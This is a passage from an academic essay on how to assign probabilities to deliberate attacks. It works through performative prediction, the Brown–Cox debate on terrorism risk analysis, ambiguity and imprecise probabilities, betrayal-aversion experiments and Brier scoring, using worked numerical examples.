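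The forecaster also needs to know $R$. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that this includes knowing how far people will believe the forecast, so a correct public forecast may exist even if no one can find it. If the group gives the port's figure half as much weight, the response becomes $0.9 - 0.3p$ and the self-confirming figure rises from 0.5625 to about 0.69.

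Palacio-Vera's own model relaxes this requirement by letting people revise their expectations after each mistake. He divides them into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers avoiding a busy road, and "trackers", who do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe her. If everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecast, a correct public forecast may be possible even when a correct private one isn't. But the model describes very large groups in which no single person matters, so it suits motorists better than a few people planning an attack.

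### Responses that jump

Continuity is a strong assumption. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) reports that critics, including Richard Henshel in 1995, thought this assumption so unlike real social behaviour that the theorem rarely applies. Jordan (1980) found in *On the predictability of economic events* that even in otherwise well-behaved model economies, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

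When a single group is deciding whether to attack, we might expect the probability of an attack to jump as the published estimate changes. Suppose the group attacks if the published probability is below 0.3 and otherwise does not. Any figure below 0.3 then makes an attack certain, and any other figure rules one out, so no published probability is correct.

But $R$ can be smooth for an analyst who doesn't know the group's threshold. If she thinks it is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, her probability that it is above $p$ is $1 - p$. This is also her probability of an attack if she publishes $p$, so she can publish 0.5 and believe it. If she then learns that the threshold is exactly 0.3, she can no longer publish any probability that she would believe.

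When the same situation comes up many times, she can also randomize. Perdomo (2025) proved in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* that a forecaster can always find public predictions that match outcomes on average, however abruptly people respond to them. If she knows the threshold is 0.3, for example, she could publish 0.29 on a random 30 percent of occasions and 0.31 on the rest. An attack would follow every forecast of 0.29 and none of 0.31, so attacks would occur 30 percent of the time, and her average forecast would be 0.304. Her forecasts would pass a check that treats 0.29 and 0.31 as nearly the same, but fail one that examines them separately.

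The error in Perdomo's method shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations, so the method could suit an inspector who sees thousands of containers a year, but it doesn't help an analyst who has to forecast one attack.

Perdomo also showed that a forecast can match outcomes without being good. For example, smugglers might respond so that whatever probability of smuggling the port publishes comes true. The port's forecasts would then be perfectly calibrated whether it published 0.5 every day or 0 every day. But forecasts of 0.5 would be as uninformative as a coin toss, while forecasts of 0 would result in no smuggling.

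### Performative prediction

Perdomo's proof belongs to *performative prediction*, a branch of machine learning that he and several colleagues founded in 2020. The field studies models whose predictions change the data they are meant to predict. Sometimes a prediction changes only the outcome. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a school that predicts which students won't graduate and gives them extra help, so that more of them graduate.

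A model is *performatively stable* if no other model in its class would do better on the data that result from using it. The figure of 0.5625 is stable because an analyst who publishes it in many similar cases will see attacks in 56.25 percent of them and have no reason to change it.

The usual way to deal with changing data is to keep retraining the model. The 2020 work proved that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the population doesn't respond too strongly. For the port, with forecasts scored by squared error, the condition is that a change in the published figure produces a smaller change in the probability of attack. The slope of 0.6 meets this condition. The successive figures of 0.9, 0.36, 0.684 and 0.4896 alternate above and below 0.5625, and each is 60 percent as far from it as the one before. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative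 Prediction* (2026) extends this kind of result to any learning algorithm whose average loss per round approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight.

A stable forecast does not necessarily have the smallest possible error. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, in which a forecaster fits her forecast to the world as it is, from *steering*, in which she changes the world to make it easier to predict. If the port pays its analyst according to squared error, her expected penalty for publishing $p$ is $0.9 - 2.4p + 2.2p^2$, which is smallest at about 0.545, slightly below the correct figure. Publishing 0.545 raises the probability of an attack to about 0.573. She gains by making an attack more likely, though the gain is tiny in this example, because an event is easier to predict the further its probability is from one half.

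The director wants fewer attacks rather than an accurate forecast, and she could lower the probability of an attack to 0.3 by announcing that one is certain. That would be a lie, and it would stop working as soon as the group noticed that the port always announces the same thing.

### One forecast for each defence

The port may be able to avoid the problem by publishing a separate probability for each defence. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with a stylized epidemic. Officials impose social distancing if the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, and many infections follow exactly when they don't impose it, so no single forecast can be right. But the forecaster can say that there will be many infections without distancing and few with it, which is true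 whatever the officials do.

Adversarial risk analysis does the same thing when it gives the attacker a separate probability for each defence. This works if the forecast affects the attack only through the defence. Boeken and colleagues prove that this condition is both necessary and sufficient when the analyst assumes only which things influence which. If the attacker reads the forecast and changes its plan because of it, as Brown and Cox's first attacker does, separate probabilities for each defence don't solve the problem.

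Paying an analyst for accurate forecasts of this kind can also reward her for lying. Suppose an attack has probability 0.4 if the port hires guards and 0.95 if it doesn't, and the director chooses whichever option has the lower forecast. The port scores the analyst by squared error on the forecast for the option it takes. If she is honest, the port hires guards and her expected penalty is 0.4 × 0.6, or 0.24. If she falsely claims that an attack is certain with guards, the port doesn't hire them, and her expected penalty falls to 0.95 × 0.05, or about 0.05. Nobody can check her false forecast, because the port never hires the guards.

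Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary scoring rules generally fail in this way. One of their remedies is to pay the analyst mostly according to how well things turn out for the director, plus a small, suitably scaled reward for accuracy.

### An attacker who does research first

Brown and Cox's second argument applies even if nobody outside the port sees the estimate. For example, an attacker has the resources for only one of two plans and cares only about succeeding. Both sides know that plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B 60 percent. A successful attack would kill 1 million people if the defender had spent nothing on defending against that plan, 200,000 if she had split her budget between the two plans, and 100,000 if she had spent it all on that plan.

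On what both sides know now, B is the better plan. A conventional analysis therefore gives B a probability of 1 and tells the defender to put everything into defending against it. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 he learns that it will, and carries it out. With probability 0.4 he learns that it won't, and tries A instead, which works 30 percent of the time. Compared with having no defence, the expected numbers of lives saved are:

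- Defending only against B: 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000.
- Splitting the budget: 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000.

The conventional advice leads to 36,000 deaths on average, because it leaves no protection against A when the attacker discovers that B won't work.

The attacker's research matters only if it could change which plan he chooses. In a variation of the example, the attacker can refine his estimate for B to either 0.4 or 0.8, and his estimate for A to either 0.25 or 0.35. B is still the better plan whatever he finds, so the defender should concentrate on it after all.

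Brown and Cox conclude that attack probabilities depend on what the attacker knows, not on what the defender knows. But the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 in their calculation belong to the defender. Once the attacker has done his research, he has no doubt about which plan he will choose. She doesn't know what he found, so she averages over what he could have found:

$$p_D(a) = \sum_r p_D(r)\, p_D(a \mid r),$$

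where $r$ is the result of his research and $a$ is his choice. This is the same kind of average that she took over how much he minds failing. The 576,000 lives come from an ordinary expected utility calculation with ordinary degrees of belief.

The example is therefore a good argument against leaving the attacker's learning out of the model. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model what an attacker may find out, for instance with decision trees. They object to stopping the model before that point and giving his choice a probability based only on present information. Ezell and colleagues could reply that the defender's present information includes the fact that the attacker will do research. That defends their principle, but an expert asked only how likely plan B is may well forget to account for the research.

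### When the weak point is the strong point

Brown and Cox's third argument, about past attacks, is harder to answer. They imagine a record of 2,111 attacks of types A and B, and a defender who can strengthen her defences against only one type.

| Attackers | Type A: successes out of attempts | Type B: successes out of attempts |
|---|---|---|
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
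| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |

The defender sees only the first row. Type A attacks seem about four times as likely to succeed as type B, so she strengthens her defences against type A and isn't worried that some attackers will switch to type B. But each kind of attacker has had nearly twice the success rate with type B as with type A. Type A looks more dangerous in the combined record only because the elite attackers nearly always used it.

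Suppose the new defences lead every attacker to switch to type B, and the mix of elite and ordinary attackers stays the same. The defender would expect 11 percent of attacks to succeed. Based on the separate figures for elite and ordinary attackers, about 49 percent would succeed, up from 29 percent before she added the defences.

Statisticians call such a reversal Simpson's paradox, and it can occur without an opponent. For example, one make of pump may seem unreliable only because engineers installed it in the harshest conditions. In the defender's case, her decision changes who uses which attack, so the combined success rates stop applying as soon as she acts on them.

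The example is less clear-cut than Brown and Cox suggest, because the 91 percent figure comes from only 11 attacks. If elite attackers do so much better with type B, it is odd that they chose it only about once in a hundred attacks. They may have used it only when they saw an unusually good opening, in which case the hundreds who switch wouldn't succeed nearly as often. Brown and Cox say that the attackers exploit local knowledge of opportunities, which makes this more likely.

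If the defender suspects there are two kinds of attacker, she can put probabilities on how many attackers are elite and how well the elite ones do, and average as before. She can't do this if the idea has never occurred to her. In the example with two plans, she at least knew what the attacker could find out.

### Ezell's reply and the rejoinder

Ezell and Collins (2011) responded in the same issue of *Risk Analysis*, in *Letter to the Editor*. Brown and Cox quote them as saying that the critics had repackaged limitations Ezell and colleagues had already identified, and had overlooked the "obvious fact" that intelligence analysts, when assessing the probability of attack, consider what terrorists know. Ezell and Collins also complained that toy examples don't prove the proposed methods would work on problems of realistic size.

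Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't take account of what terrorists know when the terrorists know more than the analysts. They formalised this using *information partitions*, which group together the situations a person can't tell apart. After his research, the attacker can tell situations in which plan B works from those in which it doesn't, but the defender can't. The attacker's probabilities for his own actions can then be "mathematically unmeasurable" on the defender's partition, meaning that her information doesn't determine them.

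This is correct, but it doesn't prevent her from having a probability of her own. Suppose somebody tosses a fair coin, looks at it and covers it with a cup. The person who looked gives heads a probability of 0 or 1, and nobody else can work out which. The others can still reasonably believe to degree one half that the coin landed heads. They need a probability for each thing the person might have seen, and assigning these is easy for a coin but may be very hard for an armed group.

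Brown and Cox defended toy examples on the grounds that one counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right, and the record of 2,111 attacks does refute the claim that threat, vulnerability and consequence always contain enough information to choose a defence. But a counterexample can't show how often the formula goes wrong in practice. It also doesn't address the complaint about size, which was about the methods they wanted to use instead.

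The two sides also disagreed about whether experts can forecast such events. Brown and Cox had cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock for the claim that experts' forecasts of political events tend to be slightly less useful than random guesses. Ezell and Collins objected that Brown and Cox were dismissing the intelligence community without proof. They pointed to a crisis-warning system run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, with targets of 80 percent accuracy and 70 percent precision (the share of its warnings that turn out to be right).

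Brown and Cox replied with an evaluation of that system, which found that very simple models using the previous period's events and a few facts such as population size came close to the targets. A model that only repeats the last period's events can score well because most countries at peace stay at peace and most wars continue, but it misses every outbreak and ending. This is a good reason not to be impressed by 80 percent accuracy. The evaluation is much weaker evidence about intelligence analysts, because it tested statistical models of national crises, not anyone's judgement of a particular group.

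### When nobody knows what the attacker can find out

The defender could average over the results of the attacker's research because Brown and Cox assume she knows what he could research. A real defender may not know that. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can find out in advance whether each plan will work. He chooses A if both will and gives up if neither will, so he tries A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6, or 0.42.

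| What the attacker can find out | Probability of A | Probability of B | Lives saved by defending only against B | Lives saved by splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that matters | 0 | 1 | 540,000 | 480,000 |
| Whether B will work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 540,000 | 576,000 |
| Whether each plan will work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 378,000 | 576,000 |

(At one point Brown and Cox write that the probability of A could be 0.3, 0.4 or 1. The last figure should be 0, as in the first row.)

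They call these pairs of probabilities an *uncertainty set*, a term from robust optimization, a branch of mathematics for finding decisions that hold up under a range of assumptions. Every pair is consistent with what the defender knows. They advise her to choose the defence with the smallest worst-case expected loss over the whole set, rather than pick one pair. Here, that means splitting the budget.

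They also say that the defender's risk is lowest in the third case, because only then might there be no attack. By their own numbers this is wrong. An attacker who knows more may attack less often and still do more harm. Here the probability of an attack falls from 1 to 0.72, but he now attacks only when he is sure to succeed, so the probability of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72.

The defender can also assign probabilities to the rows of the table. If only the first two rows are possible, splitting the budget is better when her probability that he can research B is above 0.625. If only the first and third are possible, splitting is better when her probability for the third is above about 0.23. As in the screening example, she needs only enough evidence to put her probability clearly above or below the threshold. A report that the group has built a copy of the port's scanner might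 be enough.

Brown and Cox's objection is strongest when she has no such evidence. If only the first two rows are possible, she could coherently put the probability that he can research B at 50 percent or at 70 percent. At 50 percent she would spend the whole budget on defending against B, and at 70 percent she would split it.

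## What can be done when no single probability is defensible?

Brown and Cox told the defender to keep every probability that fits what she knows, because she can't tell what the attacker has found out. A port director can also end up with a range of probabilities because her experts disagree or the evidence is too thin to favour one figure. De Finetti would still have asked her for one fair price for a ticket that pays out if the attack happens. The best-known reason to doubt that she needs a single probability comes from a puzzle about coloured balls.

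### Ellsberg's urn

An urn contains 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. In the version of this problem on EconPort, a website for teaching economics, a player wins \$100 for correctly betting on the colour of a ball drawn from the urn. Many people would rather bet on red than on black, but many of the same people would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow".

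Each time, they choose the bet with known chances, which are 1/3 for red and 2/3 for black or yellow. No single probability for black explains both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black has a probability below 1/3. Yellow adds the same probability to both bets in the second choice, so preferring "black or yellow" implies that black has a probability above 1/3.

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that many reasonable people do not want to follow Savage's axioms in such situations. He thought their choices were deliberate and orderly, and that a simple rule could describe them. Economists now call uncertainty with unknown probabilities *ambiguity*.

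A set of probabilities, rather than a single one, can represent such a person's beliefs. *Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) defines a *credal set* as a closed, convex set of probability measures, meaning that it includes its end points and every average of its members. For a single attack, this is an interval, such as 0.1 to 0.4.

Someone who assigns an event the probability interval 0.1 to 0.4 will pay up to 10 cents for a ticket that pays \$1 if the event happens. She will sell the ticket for 40 cents or more, and at prices in between she will neither buy nor sell. No bookmaker can guarantee a profit from her, because a person with a single fixed probability inside the interval would also accept every bet she accepts.

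### Three rules for one purchase

Suppose the director's probability of an attack, $p$, is anywhere from 0.1 to 0.4. An attack would cause a loss of 100 units. A protective measure costs 15 units and halves that loss, without affecting whether the group attacks. Her expected loss is $100p$ without the measure and $15 + 50p$ with it, so the measure lowers her expected loss only if $p$ is above 0.3.

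*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) reports that decision theorists agree on rejecting an option if another is at least as good in every case and better in some. That rule eliminates no options here, because each is better over part of the range. The director needs another rule, and there are three main candidates.

The first is to minimize the *worst-case expected loss*. The worst case is $p = 0.4$, where she expects to lose 40 units without the measure and 35 with it, so she buys it. *Partially Identified Ambiguity* (2026) connects this rule with a 1989 model by the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. The rule also explains the choices in Ellsberg's urn, where black could have any probability from 0 to 2/3. In the worst case, red wins with probability 1/3 and black with 0, while "red or yellow" wins with probability 1/3 and "black or yellow"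 with 2/3.

*Minimax regret* compares each option with the best she could have done if she had known $p$. She loses 5 units more than she needed to if she doesn't buy the measure and $p$ is 0.4, and 10 more if she buys it and $p$ is 0.1. The rule picks the option with the smaller maximum regret, so she doesn't buy.

She could also average the range into a single probability. At the midpoint, 0.25, she expects to lose 25 units without the measure and 27.5 with it, so again she doesn't buy it.

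The last two rules always agree in a choice like this one. The measure's net benefit is $50p - 15$, which ranges from −10 to 5. The sizes of those two endpoints are also the two maximum regrets, so comparing the regrets is the same as checking whether the midpoint, −2.5, is above or below zero. *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* (2024) finds the same agreement for a planner choosing between an existing policy of known value and a new one whose value she knows only within bounds.

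With more options, the rules can come apart completely. Suppose a contractor offers to prevent all the damage for 29 units.

| Option | Expected loss at 0.1 | At 0.25 | At 0.4 | Maximum regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 10 | 25 | 40 | 11 |
| Buy the measure | 20 | 27.5 | 35 | 10 |
| Hire the contractor | 29 | 29 | 29 | 19 |

The director now hires the contractor under the worst-case rule, does nothing if she uses the midpoint, and buys the measure under minimax regret. Her choice under minimax regret has switched from doing nothing to buying the measure because of an offer that she turns down and that gave her no information about the attack. Many decision theorists think this is a serious fault in minimax regret.

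The director may not need any of these rules. In *Robustness for Adversarial Risk Analysis*, Ríos Insua, Ruggeri and colleagues (2016) recommend using one only if the best defence changes across the attackers she finds plausible and she cannot narrow that range further. They then suggest using minimax regret and reporting the decision with a warning that it isn't robust.

### Does she have to act on some number anyway?

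An orthodox Bayesian can object that the director must still decide whether to buy the measure. If she buys it, she acts as if $p$ were at least 0.3, so she may as well say so and defend the figure.

That is true of any one purchase but not of all her choices together, since the people in Ellsberg's example act as if black were less likely than 1/3 in one bet and more likely in the next. The Bayesian replies that this inconsistency is a mistake. So the objection doesn't settle much unless there is a separate reason to think they are mistaken.

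Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, tried to supply one with a version of the Dutch book argument in which the bets come one after another. Suppose an analyst with no stake in the port has the interval 0.1 to 0.4 for the probability of an attack. A bookmaker offers to sell her, for \$20, a ticket that pays \$100 if there is an attack. She knows that, whatever she answers, he will then offer to buy an identical ticket from her for \$25. Taken alone, the first bet could lose her \$10 on average and the second could lose her \$15, so a worst-case rule rejects both. But accepting both would have made her \$5 for certain. Anyone with a single probability accepts at least one bet, because she buys if that probability is above 0.2 and sells if it is below 0.25.

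Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, reply that Elga's assumptions are too strong and that people with imprecise probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions. Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, also rejects Elga's argument. One way for the analyst to avoid the problem is to look ahead. If she has bought the first ticket, selling the second guarantees her \$5, while keeping her position could lose her \$10 on average, so she will sell. Knowing this, she buys the first ticket because it leads to a certain \$5. Elga's argument works against someone who judges each bet in isolation, which is a poor way to apply any rule.

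Using the midpoint of a range of probabilities can lead to a guaranteed loss. Suppose three experts agree that a group will attack exactly one of three ports, but each gives a different port a probability of 0.6 and the other two 0.2 each. The range for every port is then 0.2 to 0.6, with a midpoint of 0.4. An analyst who uses these midpoints will pay up to \$0.40 for a ticket that pays \$1 if a given port is attacked, and so up to \$1.20 for three tickets that together pay exactly \$1. Averaging the experts' whole forecasts avoids this, because it gives each port 1/3. Elga wrote that the midpoint rule makes people bet as if they had precise probabilities, but published a correction after the philosopher Sarah Moss gave a counterexample.

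### Evidence that widens the range

New information can widen a set of probabilities, an effect philosophers call *dilation*. Suppose the analyst tosses a fair coin and doesn't look at it. She knows almost nothing about a second armed group, so her probability that it is planning an attack runs from 0.1 to 0.9. An informer who has seen the coin and knows the group's plans tells her only whether the two "match", meaning either heads and a plan or tails and no plan.

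If they match, the coin landed heads if and only if there is a plan, so her probability of heads now ranges from 0.1 to 0.9. If they don't match, it landed heads if and only if there is no plan, which gives the same range. Either message therefore widens her probability of heads from one half to this interval.

Before the message, she would pay \$45 for a ticket that pays \$100 on heads, because she would gain \$5 on average. After either message, she would reject the same ticket under the worst-case rule, because she could lose \$35 on average. She would therefore pay a little not to hear the informer.

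Defenders of imprecise probabilities can say that the wide range is accurate, because the message links the coin to something she knows little about. I think that is right about her beliefs, but it doesn't solve the problem with her behaviour.

Buying the ticket whatever the informer says would gain her \$5 on average for every probability in her set, but she abandons that plan once she hears him. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) finds a similar problem in statistics, where rules chosen for their worst-case guarantees can lead to recommendations that aren't credible once the data arrive. It proposes criteria under which the advance plan and the later choice agree. In the coin example, she could make them agree by planning from the start to refuse the ticket, but she would then turn down a good bet on a fair coin.

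### Do worst-case rules overspend?

Suppose there are 20 ports like the director's, each with the range 0.1 to 0.4. The worst-case rule treats every port as if its probability were 0.4, so the government buys the measure at all of them, for a total of 300 units. If the probabilities average 0.25, the measures prevent 250 units of damage, and the government is 50 units worse off.

The rule also makes the director willing to pay more when the evidence is worse, which gives an agency that wants a bigger budget a reason to keep its probability estimates vague. The most she would pay for the measure is 50 times her highest probability, which is 20 units if her range ends at 0.4 and 30 if it ends at 0.6.

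She can soften the rule by putting a weight $w$ on the top of the range and $1-w$ on the bottom. She then buys if $0.4w + 0.1(1-w)$ is above 0.3, so $w$ must be above 2/3. A Bayesian will point out that, for this purchase, she is using the weighted average as a single probability.

Worst-case rules don't always favour spending. In the container-screening example, the director assumed an attack would come whatever happened, and so left the port unscreened. Under the worst-case rule, the planner in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo* keeps the existing policy regardless of the evidence, because the new policy could always turn out worse.

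The worst-case rule can undervalue research for the same reason. Iskandar (2026), in *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities*, measures what information is worth to someone who uses a particular decision rule. Suppose a report would narrow the director's range to a single figure. By this measure, the report is worth nothing to her under the worst-case rule, because the figure might be 0.4, and she would then expect to lose 35 units, the same as without the report. Under minimax regret, the report is worth up to 5 units, since it removes a regret of 5. Iskandar also shows that the worst-case rule can overvalue other kinds of information, putting their value higher than it would be under any single probability in the set.

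### Do people treat another person's choice like a lottery?

In *Trust, risk and betrayal*, Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004) tested whether trusting a stranger is the same as taking a bet. In their trust game, the first player could choose \$10 each for himself and a partner, or let the partner decide. The partner could then choose \$15 each, or \$22 for himself and \$8 for the first player. A first player who cares only about his own average winnings should trust if the chance that the partner will choose \$15 each is above 2/7, or about 0.29.

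The first player didn't know the chance of the good outcome. He stated the lowest chance at which he would take the risk. If the share of fair partners in his session was at least that high, his own partner's decision counted, and otherwise he got the \$10. In two other versions, a marble drawn from a bowl decided the outcome. The chance of the good outcome was 29 percent, the same as in the trust game, where 9 of 31 partners were fair.

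| What decides the outcome | First players | Mean lowest probability | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| A marble, with no second person | 25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| A marble, with a second person who gets the partner's payoff | 29 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| The partner | 31 | 0.54 | 0.50 |

People demanded much better odds when a partner decided the outcome than when a marble did, even though the payoffs were the same. Chance would rarely produce so large a difference. Bohnet and Zeckhauser attribute it to *betrayal aversion*, an extra cost of losing because somebody let you down. Someone who values money in proportion to its amount and accepts no probability below 0.54 is treating the \$8 outcome as if it were worth about \$4. Bohnet and Zeckhauser acknowledge that their data would also fit other explanations, such as a dislike of losing control. Bohnet, Greig and colleagues later ran the comparison in Brazil,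 China, Oman, Switzerland, Turkey and the United States (*Betrayal Aversion*), and people again generally demanded a higher probability when the risk came from another person.

Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, suggested instead that the first players' answers could reflect a dislike of unknown probabilities, since they didn't know how many partners were fair. Bohnet and Zeckhauser had argued that this shouldn't matter, because a person's lowest acceptable probability doesn't depend on what they think the actual probability is. Li and colleagues replied that this holds for people who maximize expected utility, which most people in experiments don't do.

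Li and colleagues assigned each of 248 students in Rotterdam to one of three kinds of uncertainty. 88 students bet on which of three letters was on a card from a deck of unknown composition, 80 on which of three snacks a partner had chosen, and 80 on which of three divisions of money a partner had chosen in a trust game. Each student could win €15 by betting on one outcome or on two of the three. The researchers then found the known chance of winning €15 that the student considered as good as the bet.

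With the cards, the average student treated a bet on one letter as equal to a 33 percent chance and a bet on two letters as equal to about 60 percent. Someone indifferent to ambiguity would have averaged 33 and 67. Li and colleagues calculate two numbers from such answers. *Ambiguity aversion* is 1 minus the sum of the two averages, here 0.07. *Insensitivity* measures how little the answers change between less likely and more likely events, and is 0 for someone who responds fully.

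| Source of the uncertainty | Mean ambiguity aversion | Mean insensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.07 | 0.20 |
| Partner's choice of snack | 0.01 | 0.20 |
| Partner's choice in the trust game | −0.05 | 0.28 |

The students disliked ambiguity about the cards but not about people. Li and colleagues found no betrayal aversion, since the students were no more averse to a partner who could betray them than to one choosing a snack. But the students were less sensitive to the odds in the trust game, so they preferred to bet on the partner when winning was unlikely and on the card when it was likely.

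This is good evidence that ambiguity can distort comparisons between people and lotteries, but weaker evidence that betrayal doesn't hurt, because a student could win the same €15 by betting that the partner would be selfish. Results from other experiments conflict. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* describes two studies with 841 participants, which made the perceived odds in the trust game and the lottery equal on average. People were more willing to risk money on a person than on the lottery. *What you don’t know won’t hurt you* kept the probability of betrayal fixed and found that people invested about a third less when they could learn that a partner had betrayed them.

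These experiments describe what people do, and none shows that a rational person should treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently. Someone who hates betrayal can still maximize expected utility, because the hurt is part of the outcome. If the director thinks an attack is worse than an accident that does the same damage, she should similarly raise her figure for the loss and leave the probability alone. Insensitivity is harder to defend, because it means responding too little to the odds.

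### Belief and Plausibility

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes reporting the evidence for and against an event separately. The paper, written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is about the probability that AI causes a catastrophe. Lohn argues that ignorance matters much more than randomness in this question, so a single probability hides most of what a decision maker needs to know.

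He illustrates this with a six-sided die. One side has a star, two are blank, and nobody has seen the other three. The evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which he calls *Belief*, though it isn't a degree of belief in the betting sense. Only two sides definitely have no star, so the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Someone who asks for a probability might get 1/3, the share of stars on the seen sides. The gap between Belief and Plausibility measures ignorance, and with no ignorance all three numbers are equal.

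Lohn writes an expert's opinion as a triplet $[C, N, I]$ whose values add up to 1, where $C$ is certainty that the catastrophe will happen, $N$ is certainty that it won't, and $I$ is ignorance. Belief is $C$, Plausibility is $C + I$, and he calculates the probability as $C/(C+N)$. He applies this to two groups of forecasters whose probabilities of a catastrophe were 0.001 and 0.25. Their triplets could have been [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], in which case they would agree on how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, but disagree about the evidence against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the forecasters for triplets, so this is only a possible explanation of their disagreement.

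The method is a version of Dempster-Shafer theory, which the statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. Its main drawback appears when an analyst combines experts' judgements. If two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of a catastrophe, the analyst first has to decide whether the remaining 85 and 80 percent represent ignorance or evidence against it. If they represent evidence against it, the experts partly contradict each other, with a total conflict of 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29. Dempster's rule removes this conflict and scales up what is left, while Ronald Yager's rule counts the conflict as ignorance.

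| What the remaining 85 and 80 percent stand for | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Either | 0.32 | 1 |
| Evidence against | Dempster | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Evidence against | Yager | 0.03 | 0.32 |

The same two opinions therefore give a Belief from 0.03 to 0.32. If the experts had read the same articles, they wouldn't be independent, and Lohn would use a third method that works more like averaging. He calls these varied and sometimes paradoxical results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities, which they have practised more.

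Lohn's formula for probability, $C/(C+N)$, can also turn weak evidence into certainty. If an expert's triplet is [0.15, 0, 0.85], she has weak evidence for a catastrophe and none against, yet the formula gives a catastrophe a probability of 1. High Plausibility can mislead too, though Lohn suggests that alarmingly large figures may motivate more aggressive policy. In the triplet [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997 and the absence of one has a Plausibility of 0.999. Both are high only because the expert knows almost nothing.

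Lohn wants policymakers to also ask how strong the evidence is for an event and how strong it is against it. These two questions take little effort and are useful even without the mathematics. The port director might get the triplet [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] in reply, which gives a Belief of 0.1 and a Plausibility of 0.4. She would then know that her range is wide because evidence is missing, which is a reason to collect more. But Lohn offers no rule for choosing an action. His formula gives a probability of attack of about 0.14, at which she shouldn't buy the measure, but she should buy it at the Plausibility of 0.4.

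## How accurate are probabilities for what people will decide?

The two analysts who read the same file and put the probability of an attack at 0.001 and 0.6 were both coherent, so the director can't use coherence to choose between them. A range of probabilities doesn't help her much either if its ends come from experts who are usually wrong. To find out whose probabilities to trust, she has to compare many past forecasts from each person with what happened.

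### Scoring a set of forecasts

Suppose three analysts forecast the same ten events. Four of the first five events happen, but only one of the last five.

| Analyst | Forecast for each of the first five | Forecast for each of the last five | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.16 |
| Second | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

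The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, where an event counts as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A lower score is better. The first analyst is off by 0.2 on eight events and by 0.8 on two, so her score is (8 × 0.04 + 2 × 0.64)/10 = 0.16. As long as her forecasts don't affect what anybody does, she gets the best expected score by stating what she believes.

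The second analyst is perfectly calibrated, because half the events happened, but he is no help in telling likely events from unlikely ones. That ability is called *discrimination*. The third analyst sorts the events as well as the first but overstates her confidence. The Brier score combines the two qualities:

$$\text{Brier score} = \bar{o}(1-\bar{o}) - D + C.$$

Here $\bar{o}$ is the share of events that happened. The other two terms group together events that received the same forecast. Discrimination, $D$, is the average squared distance between how often the events in each group happened and $\bar{o}$. The calibration error, $C$, is the average squared distance between each group's forecast and how often its events happened. For the third analyst, the sum is 0.25 − 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.20.

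The first term depends only on the questions, so Brier scores from different sets of questions are hard to compare. If one event in ten happens, a forecaster who knows only the base rate and always says 0.1 scores 0.09, which is better than the first analyst's 0.16. Tetlock and Mellers (2014), in *Judging political judgment*, compare this to forecasting the weather, which is much easier in Phoenix than in St. Louis.

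### What one outcome can show

A single outcome is weak evidence about a forecast's accuracy. Suppose one analyst gives an attack within a year a probability of 0.02, another gives it 0.2, and no attack happens. The first analyst gave that outcome a probability of 0.98 and the second gave it 0.8, so it favours the first by a factor of only about 1.2. An attack would have favoured the second by a factor of ten, but it still wouldn't have shown that 0.2 was right.

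Tetlock and Mellers give the example of forecasting whether Chinese and Japanese forces would have a fatal clash in the East China Sea by a certain date. If there is no clash, the forecasters who gave it a low probability get better scores. But the two countries may have been so close to a clash that one nervous junior officer could have started it. Those who gave it a higher probability can therefore reasonably say that it nearly happened, although forecasters can say this after almost any mistake.

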